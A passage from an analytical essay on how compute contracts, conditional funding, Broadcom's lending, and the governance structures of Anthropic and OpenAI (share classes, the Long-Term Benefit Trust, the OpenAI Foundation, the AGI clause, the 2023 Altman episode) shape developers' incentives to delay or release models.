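Anthropic owes the three minimums whether or not it uses the computing power. Google's and Amazon's contracts include a true-up, so Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum. Anthropic can cancel Amazon's contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't correct it. It can cancel Microsoft's for a breach, or cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver. None of these grounds would apply if Anthropic decided to slow down because its own model was dangerous.

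Amazon's minimum averages about $917 million a month over ten years. Anthropic owes this whether or not it delays, so a delay doesn't save it the money it would otherwise have spent on computing power. In the earlier example of a month's delay, the developer's threshold for waiting was V/D, its lost profit divided by its loss in an accident. If the developer pays only for the computing power it uses, V is the lost sales minus the cost of the computing power they would have needed. If it has to pay for the computing power anyway, V is all the lost sales, so the threshold is higher.

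Suppose a delay would cost Anthropic $1 billion in sales that would have used $300 million of Amazon's computing power, and an accident would cost it $50 billion. With payment by use, it should wait if the testing cuts the risk by more than 1.4 percentage points. If the $300 million falls within Amazon's minimum and Anthropic has no other use for the capacity, the threshold is 2 points. A test that cut the risk by 1.7 points would be worth the delay under the first contract but not under the second. (Only the minimum is a real figure here.)

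The effect is probably weaker than this at the moment because Anthropic is short of computing power. The technology analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. If Anthropic delayed a model, it could use the freed capacity to serve those customers or run more safety tests. If it can also make up for a quiet month by using more later in the contract, it might not owe any extra payment. The minimums would matter much more if demand for AI fell and the capacity stood idle.

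Fixed bills can also put pressure on a developer to grow quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers have made no similar commitment to keep spending. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If a rival releases a better model while Anthropic is still testing its own, some of those customers may switch and not come back. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

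Revenue growth has so far made these commitments easier to meet. Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of it a year later. The company attributed the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. A long delay that stopped revenue growing would quickly make these fixed costs large relative to revenue again. This share had already risen to about 58% in the third quarter of 2026.

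### Funding that depends on revenue or capacity

Some of the investors' money is conditional. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Amazon's conditions seem to concern computing capacity instead. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that in April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones.

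The type of condition in a contract could affect how cautious a developer is. A developer that holds a model back can still meet a capacity target by taking delivery of chips and using them for research or safety tests, but it has to sell something to meet a revenue target. Revenue is also easy to measure, and by Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, rewarding easily measured results can draw effort away from safety work.

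Suppose Google agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares if Anthropic's revenue reached $40 billion over six months, and Anthropic expects $40.5 billion. A delay that cost $1 billion in sales would make it miss the target. Anthropic would not receive Google's $10 billion, but it would keep the shares and could sell them to someone else. If other investors paid only $9.5 billion for them, missing the target would have cost Anthropic another $500 million. If no one else would buy them, it might have to cut its plans.

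A revenue target therefore creates the most pressure when a developer is close to it. If Anthropic expected to earn $50 billion, the same delay would make no difference to Google's payment, and if it expected $30 billion, rushing out a model probably wouldn't help. Outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to Google's revenue targets, because the company blacked them out before publishing the contracts. It also blacked out the capacity figures in Amazon's agreement and the price of Google's chips. Securities rules allow this when a company treats information as confidential and not material to shareholders, but such a target could still affect when a developer releases a model.

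AMD committed up to $5 billion in equity investment to Anthropic, alongside 2 gigawatts of its own chips, according to Forkast. Such an investment resembles a discount for a large customer. It gives Anthropic a reason to keep expanding, but AMD has little reason to care which model runs on the chips or when Anthropic releases it.

### Broadcom as supplier and lender

Broadcom owns only about 0.1% of Anthropic, but its contracts could affect the company more than those of much larger shareholders. It agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion by accepting convertible notes instead of rent on chips, so Anthropic can't draw any of the money in cash. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic did not expect to issue any of the notes before it went public.

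Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% annual interest, and those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Every quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it. If Anthropic paid for $1 billion of rent with a note and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%.

Anthropic also warned that certain defaults could make a substantial part of its lease payments due immediately and limit its ability to use the notes to pay them. Reuters reported at the start of October that the lease alone came to $125.2 billion over five years. A developer with a debt like this would be reluctant to do anything that might reduce its income enough to cause a default. Holding back one model for a month would be very unlikely to do that, but withdrawing its main models for six months might.

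Anthropic said in the prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender created "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. Broadcom might want to sell its equipment to whoever pays most, but as a lender it would also want Anthropic to have enough equipment to earn money and repay the debt. As long as Anthropic keeps paying, neither role gives Broadcom much reason to prefer a fast release to a careful one.

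Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) have since announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Lenders usually have more reason than shareholders to fear a disaster, because they can lose their money if the borrower collapses but gain nothing extra if a model does very well. But Broadcom guarantees part of the equipment's future value, which reduces the lenders' risk and perhaps also their interest in how carefully Anthropic behaves.

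### Microsoft and OpenAI after the 2026 changes

The FTC described a relationship in which Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and took a share of its revenue. The two companies have since loosened that relationship twice. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's purchases of computing power, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, more than twice Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon.

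Microsoft and OpenAI announced further amendments to their agreement in April 2026. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider, although the products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and these payments no longer depend on how far OpenAI's technology has advanced.

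Delaying a model costs a developer less if it pays its investor a share of revenue rather than a fixed amount. If OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue and lost $1 billion in sales by holding back a model, it would also pay Microsoft $200 million less, which would give Microsoft more reason to object. The $250 billion commitment and Anthropic's minimums make delay harder for the developers, because the amounts they owe don't fall with sales.

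The 2026 terms leave OpenAI more independent than it was when the FTC collected its evidence, because it can now reach customers without Microsoft. Its lasting obligations are mostly financial. Microsoft could still use OpenAI's technology until 2032 even if the two companies disagreed about how fast to proceed.

### Several suppliers and a large bank balance

Anthropic has a good argument that these contracts don't put it under an investor's control. It buys from many companies, and its minimum commitments to the three cloud providers make up only about 31% of the $895.4 billion it had committed to computing and infrastructure by November 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. If Amazon made an unreasonable demand, Anthropic could place its next large order with Google.

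It also has plenty of money. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, compared with $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had spent very little of the money it had raised and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. In November its public offering raised about $81.3 billion, some of which will have gone to existing shareholders selling their shares, and the private placement raised another $26 billion. Like the well-funded biotechnology firms in Lerner and Merges's research, it is in a strong position to refuse an investor's request.

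Some of this financial strength came from the investors themselves, since the seven companies in the placement provided nearly a quarter of the money raised in November. Anthropic's bank balance is also small compared with the about $826 billion of commitments that fall due after the first twelve months, which it can pay only if its revenue keeps growing.

Having several suppliers gives a developer less bargaining power once it owes each of them a minimum. Anthropic can send extra orders elsewhere, but it can't threaten to take away the $110 billion it has already promised Amazon. Some of the alternatives are also uncertain. Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, because Lambda missed a deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another, Nscale, depends on financing that no one has yet found. If these suppliers fail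 to deliver, Anthropic will need the large cloud companies more.

Amazon also depends on Anthropic. Anthropic's commitment equals about 19% of all the future business that Amazon's cloud division had under contract at the end of September, so cutting Anthropic off would hurt Amazon's own sales. But while computing power remains scarce, Amazon could probably rent much of the capacity to someone else, a point one provider made in internal documents that the FTC saw. This makes Amazon's position stronger in a boom, when Anthropic also finds it easiest to pay.

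Competition between suppliers protects a developer best against a demand that benefits only one of them. If Google asked Anthropic to hold back a model that threatened Gemini, Amazon and Microsoft would have a strong reason to help Anthropic refuse. Competition would help much less if Anthropic wanted to stop training more capable models for a year, because all three suppliers sell computing power and none would want a long fall in demand for it. Anthropic would still owe them its minimum payments for that year, but it would be less likely to place new orders, and investors might doubt that it could pay the later bills.

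None of this shows that an investor has pressed a developer to be less careful. The FTC says companies used their consultation rights to differing extents, but its published findings don't include a case of a cloud provider using them to speed up a release or cut back testing. Outsiders would also struggle to find such a case in the companies' filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 financial and supply relationships, but both sides named only four of them. Akamai, a cloud company, reported a relationship to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, but the prospectus never mentions it.

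A fixed payment can influence a decision even if the investor never mentions it. Anthropic's executives know what they owe Amazon each month and can take it into account before anyone at Amazon learns that a model might be late.

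## How charters and share classes limit investors' control

A large shareholder that disagrees with a company's directors can usually vote to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI have largely denied their strategic investors this power through their charters, the legal documents that define the rights of each class of share. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can still put pressure on a developer as suppliers and lenders, but they can't simply vote out directors who refuse them.

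### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes when it listed. Class F and Class T consist of one share each.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic investors | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
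| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The law requires a vote for Class N holders only in unusual cases. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, generally lets a class of shareholders vote on a charter amendment that would harm its rights. Amazon could therefore vote against a change that made its shares worth less than other shareholders', but it has no say in who runs the company.

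The general vote decides most shareholder matters, including who fills three of the seven board seats. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share keeps 50.1% of that vote however much new stock Anthropic issues. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

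This arrangement also blocks a hostile takeover. If a company bought all the stock that Amazon and Google hold, the shares would gain votes on the sale, but those votes would be part of the same 49.9%. Even a buyer that owned every Class A share would lose the general vote if the founders opposed it, and the trust would still choose the other four directors.

The founders must vote their share as a group. If a majority can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders could decide the matter. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also controls the votes of two charities that own stock, and those votes would matter more in such a dispute. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Amazon and Google would still have no general vote, but a buyer of their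 shares could then have real influence over three board seats.

Founders often keep control through multiple classes of stock. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. Anthropic's founders gained their voting majority only when the company listed, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve it.

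Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director of their own, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026). They gave up that right in return for a chance to sell their stock on the market, and the founders can now outvote everyone else for the seat.

### How the trust chooses directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic listed. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, and investors have no part in the choice. Zinner adds that trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and that one of the four board seats the trust fills requires additional approval.

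*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. They therefore can't order the company to hold back a model, but they can advise it, appoint directors who would hold the model back, and remove the directors they appointed if they disapprove of what the board does. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. That warning could matter if an investor asked for a copy of such a model.

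In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. But it hasn't always kept the majority it is entitled to. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. For about five months, the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats, and Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken a tied vote on a decision such as whether to release a model.

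The delay in filling the vacancy shows how a body with strong rights can have less influence than those rights suggest, even if no investor interferes. Good directors may be hard to find, so a vacancy doesn't mean the trust gave in to anyone.

### Who can override the trust

The rules that limit investors' control have changed, and much of the older criticism describes earlier versions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. If enough investors could abolish the trust, it could protect Anthropic from any one of them but not from all of them together.

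In June 2026, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried still described Anthropic's investors as able to end the trust and remove its directors by a supermajority vote. That autumn, loops examined the charter and found no such power. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. The power to abolish the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret until Anthropic filed it with its listing documents in October.

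According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together have been able to overrule the trust since the listing. The founders' 50.1% isn't enough without the employees, whose Class E stock lets them vote on specified protections.

Suppose the trust's directors delayed a model for six months and Amazon wanted to get rid of the trust. Amazon's own shares wouldn't help, so it would have to persuade most of the founders, and then enough employees, to vote against the trust. Many of them presumably joined Anthropic because of its stated mission, which gives them a reason to refuse, but they also own stock that a long delay might make less valuable.

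Anthropic employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. Without this rule, a competitor could gain votes on the trust's future by hiring Anthropic's staff. The rule is especially useful against Google, which has a large stake in Anthropic and many jobs for AI researchers.

### Amazon's limit and the founders' fortunes

Amazon's 12% limit on converting its notes gives Anthropic less protection, because Amazon can waive it. Shares above the limit would probably carry no general vote either. The limit may do more to ease regulators' concerns about Amazon's stake than to limit Amazon's influence over Anthropic.

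The limit also means that Amazon remains a lender, and lenders would normally recover money before shareholders if Anthropic collapsed. This priority matters little while Anthropic does well, because the unconverted notes would be worth far more as shares than Amazon paid for them. But in a disaster that nearly wiped out the shares, the notes would reduce Amazon's loss, which slightly weakens its incentive to guard against such a disaster.

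Share classes do not reduce the founders' own financial interest. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, each would lose about $1 billion on paper. All seven have promised to give away 80% of their stock, which would still leave each with a personal loss of about $200 million. Founders may also want the shares they give to charity to be worth as much as possible.

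An investor doesn't need a vote if the founders already share its goals. Amazon can call Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and argue that a delay would be bad for everyone's shares. It can also offer cheaper computing power or better loan terms, and the share structure doesn't prevent the founders from accepting.

### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI relies on a nonprofit, rather than a trust and a founders' share, to limit investors' control. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The final plan keeps the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

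According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Anthropic uses the same name for stock with no general vote. The foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum doesn't describe that power as "sole". Someone else could therefore have a right to remove directors too, but only the foundation could choose their replacements.

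Microsoft received about 27% of the new company but no right to appoint directors. It would struggle to gain that right later, because OpenAI needs the foundation's written approval to create most new kinds of stock that vote on directors. The foundation must also approve a sale of the company or a change to the company's mission. It must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a material reduction in its own rights.

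Three weeks is a short time to review a deal worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the notice doesn't count as filed until it includes all the required information, and the attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general kept the right to go to court in a dispute. These terms would prevent Microsoft from quietly buying control of OpenAI, even with the foundation's help.

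The undertakings also require OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security matters, whereas Anthropic's directors have to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose. If a delay would make the world safer but cost Microsoft $2 billion, OpenAI's directors aren't allowed to count that loss as a reason against the delay.

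Directors could still disagree about what the mission requires. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that very advanced AI benefits humanity, and a director who wants to move quickly could argue that a careful developer serves that mission by staying ahead of careless ones. The rule also covers only safety and security issues, and directors may disagree about whether a particular decision falls under it. An investor that can't appeal to its own profits has some reason to argue in terms of the mission instead.

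The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, including anything about safety, so the committee can learn about a dangerous model without relying entirely on what executives choose to tell it.

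Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one foundation director besides Kolter would serve only the foundation. It also agreed to teach directors who sit on both boards how their duties to each differ. The training may help, but these directors still have to supervise decisions they helped to make.

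Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has money at stake. It owned about 26% of OpenAI after the restructuring and planned to give $25 billion to work on health and AI safety, as Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reported. If the foundation pays for medical research with OpenAI stock, it has a charitable reason to want the price to rise, which could make it harder to stop a valuable release.

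### The clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft once gave Microsoft rights only to technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's published principles define as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board could decide that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would then have no right to the new system.

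The clause could have denied an investor access to OpenAI's most powerful system, but it also made a great deal of money depend on the definition of AGI. If Microsoft expected to earn $10 billion a year from OpenAI's technology, a declaration four years earlier than expected would have cost it $40 billion. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, or to threaten to, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration and to make as much money as possible before it came. These incentives would have had little to do with whether the system was dangerous.

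Press reports in December 2024 described a second definition, based on whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. A profit test is easier for lawyers to apply, but it is a poor test of danger because a system that could help someone make a biological weapon might never earn close to that amount.

The companies changed the clause in October 2025 to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer cut off Microsoft's rights on its own. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails that the companies didn't describe in detail. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

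This made a false declaration less likely but left OpenAI with a reason to hurry, because OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. If those payments came to $12 billion a year, reaching AGI and proving it to the panel a year sooner would have saved OpenAI that amount, regardless of the effect on safety. Microsoft, however, would have gained from a slower or more sceptical panel.

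The April 2026 amendments removed most of this incentive, because OpenAI's payments no longer depend on whether it develops AGI. OpenAI no longer saves $12 billion by developing it a year early, and Microsoft has less reason to resist an honest judgement of a model's capabilities. In this respect, the amended version is probably the best of the three for safety.

OpenAI's board can't use a declaration of AGI to take its models away from Microsoft. The Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but the California memorandum applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so whether Microsoft could use a model the committee had blocked would depend on the terms of its licence.

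### Whether independent bodies would stand firm

Fried and Idan Reiter think that bodies with too much power over investors can defeat their own purpose. Their paper, which Gioino (2026) describes in *Harvard Law*, draws on the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

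Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and state pension funds sold Unilever shares. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand, which they had tried to prevent. It later separated from its ice cream businesses. Fried and Reiter see a similar pattern at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon had to take him back.

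Fried considers Anthropic's trust more workable because its trustees know that others can dismiss them. He expects them to push for what they want but to back down if investors object strongly enough. Someone worried about safety would see this as a weakness, because the trust would be most useful when a dangerous model was also extremely profitable, which is when investors would object most. The rules that took effect with the listing reduce this concern, because the trustees now have more reason to fear the founders and employees than Amazon or Google.

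Mowshowitz makes a different complaint, that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four trustees in October 2026 were a health charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. None is known mainly for AI safety research. They may still judge risk well, and Narasimhan's experience with drug regulators is relevant to deciding whether a product has been tested enough. But they depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain what a test result means.

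*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even without owning any shares. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee.

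The lawyers who designed the trust defended it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as an attempt to develop AI responsibly through corporate governance. The aim is reasonable even if the trust can't prevent every bad decision. Without it, the founders would control the whole board through their shares, and if they left, control would pass to ordinary shareholders. The trust gives four directors authority that doesn't depend on the share price or the founders' approval.

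Critics of OpenAI's foundation doubt that it will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Fried thinks the current directors are unlikely to do anything drastic soon, partly because Altman chose them, but he thinks a later board might. He also expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for looser terms if its structure makes its shares hard to sell.

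Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, nevertheless accepts that the undertakings substantially improved the plan. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions. The coalition considers the most important to be the rule that puts the mission first in safety decisions, but it still finds the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

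The lack of public vetoes is weak evidence that either body is ineffective. If OpenAI's engineers expect the safety committee to reject a model, they may add safeguards before asking for approval, and the public would never hear about the disagreement. There would also be no public vetoes if the committee approved everything. The minutes of its meetings could settle the question, but neither developer routinely publishes such records.

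### Developers owned by a platform company

Google DeepMind has no comparable protection from its investor, because Google owns all of it. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with another of its AI teams in 2023. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google had ended the talks without granting one. DeepMind's managers can argue for a delay, but no outside trustee or foundation can appoint directors to insist on one if Google refuses.

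The one advantage of outright ownership is that the owner bears the developer's whole loss in an accident. In the earlier example of a month's delay, owning the whole developer would lower the less cautious investor's threshold for waiting from 2.1% to about 1.3%, still above the independent developer's 1%.

A developer and a minority investor could also end up at about 1.3% if they traded discounts on computing power for faster releases whenever both gained. Legal independence would then have little effect on how cautious the developer was. It would have more effect if people who gained nothing from the discount decided whether to make the trade. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to be such people, but they choose directors and leave the bargaining over computing power to executives who own shares.

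## What court records and regulators show about investor influence

A large investor can make it hard for directors to dismiss a chief executive, even when they have a clear legal right to do so. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back four days later, after Microsoft offered to hire any employee who objected. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with about $13 billion invested, but had no seat on the board.

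Outsiders know an unusual amount about Microsoft's part in these events. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, and the case made many internal messages and depositions public. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also read internal documents from Microsoft and OpenAI. Both records are incomplete, because Musk's lawyers chose exhibits that supported his case and the CMA blacked out commercial secrets.

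### Four days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

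According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), OpenAI's board did not consult Microsoft before dismissing Sam Altman, and Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did. The CMA concluded that the decision had nothing to do with Microsoft.

By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that examined more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, including replacing shares that OpenAI had promised them but not yet handed over. Late on Sunday, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman.

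On Monday, a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a petition threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft confirmed on Tuesday morning that it would hire any of them who wanted to join. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

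### Microsoft's views on the new directors

While negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible directors by text message with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its president, Brad Smith. GeekWire published many of the candidates' names in May 2026, after the court released the messages without the earlier redactions.

Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a veteran of the games industry, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon, where Gordon had been on the board for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Neither joined the board. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation,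 who became a director the following March.

Microsoft's executives didn't get everything they wanted. Smith called Summers "mercurial" and too risky, but Altman was prepared to accept him to settle the matter. Nadella responded by asking whether he could phone Summers that night.

Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but most of OpenAI's staff had an offer from Microsoft while the directors were deciding, so ignoring a strong objection from Microsoft would have been risky. The CMA nevertheless found that Microsoft's role in choosing the new board was not decisive, and that Altman, not the directors, had consulted Microsoft. It is also unclear whether Greene or Gordon would have joined if Microsoft had said nothing.

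The known objections to Greene and Gordon concerned competition, not safety. A director with ties to Google or Amazon would have seen confidential plans that involved Microsoft's technology and money. Start-ups fear similar leaks when a corporate investor joins their board, but here the investor feared leaks to its rivals.

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested for OpenAI's board had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors mature enough to make sure it "doesn't blow up". Nothing in his answer indicates that he wanted a less cautious board, but an investor that helps choose directors for their business experience and lack of ties to rivals can unintentionally leave a board short of safety expertise. OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who now chairs its safety committee, to its board in August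 2024.

### Why the dismissal failed

Staff loyalty probably put the most pressure on the board, since OpenAI would have been worth little without the people who built its models. But that pressure is hard to separate from Microsoft's offer. Just before the petition appeared, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and the staff who signed said they would go to Microsoft. Without another job to go to, an employee who resigned would have lost a salary and perhaps millions of dollars in promised shares. Microsoft was ready to replace both, which made the threat to resign much more believable.

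Some employees may have signed the petition to protect their financial interests. Press reports at the time described a plan to let staff sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An employee who hoped to sell $2 million of shares had a good reason to want the crisis over quickly, whatever they thought of Altman. The size of the petition therefore doesn't show how many people signed out of loyalty.

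The board also explained itself badly. Nadella testified that he never received a specific reason beyond the public statement, and called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he said he couldn't get clear answers from board members and thought there might have been some "jealousies". Toner and McCauley set out their concerns in *The Economist* the following May. If they had done so in November, some of the staff might have supported them, although many would still have wanted to save the share sale.

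The CMA described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft had very little direct contact with the board, and OpenAI's own staff and executives organised the petition. But the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Both conclusions can be true, because Microsoft's help may have been necessary but not sufficient. The CMA's view deserves more weight than either side's argument in the lawsuit, because the CMA had access to both companies' documents and no stake in the outcome.

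Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's staff to leave and join Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft would have had the same fear if the board had dismissed Altman for trying to release a dangerous model, and it might have made the same offer. An investor can therefore help overturn a safety decision because it wants to keep a valuable team together, even if it doesn't oppose safety.

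The effect on safety is harder to judge because nobody can observe what the old board would have done. The day after Altman's return, Meyer (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that money seemed to have won. Meyer predicted that the episode would take OpenAI further from its safety-first roots and reduce resistance to Nadella's "need for speed". However, the new board did set up a safety committee in 2024.

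Amazon or Google could in principle make Anthropic's staff a similar offer, but it would cost far more. Their two stakes alone were worth over $300 billion at Anthropic's listing price, as Lichtenberg reports, which is more than three times OpenAI's entire value in 2023. Each would also have to worry about the other hiring the best people first. Still, the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors cannot stop employees from leaving, so it could face the same problem as OpenAI's old board.

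### The seat Microsoft took and gave up

In December 2023, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board meetings. It gave up the seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and an observer was no longer necessary. Fortune carried a Bloomberg report that regulators in Europe and the United States had been pressing Microsoft to show that it kept OpenAI at arm's length. Apple had been due to take a similar role, but OpenAI decided to have no observers.

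Regulatory pressure was probably the more important reason, since an investor with $13 billion at stake would not usually lose interest in board meetings after eight months of good governance. Microsoft also lost fairly little, because its contracts already provided for regular contact between the two companies' senior managers.

According to the CMA, Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI let it appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board. Microsoft never did so, and the 2023 agreement did not include that right. Microsoft may have felt freer to look after its own interests without a seat, as did some of the corporate investors that Katila and colleagues interviewed.

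### Money and vetoes before and after the crisis

Musk's lawyers used a January 2023 memo from Smith to Microsoft's board to show how much Microsoft hoped to gain. The memo projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the investment. GeekWire reports that a footnote mentioned a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

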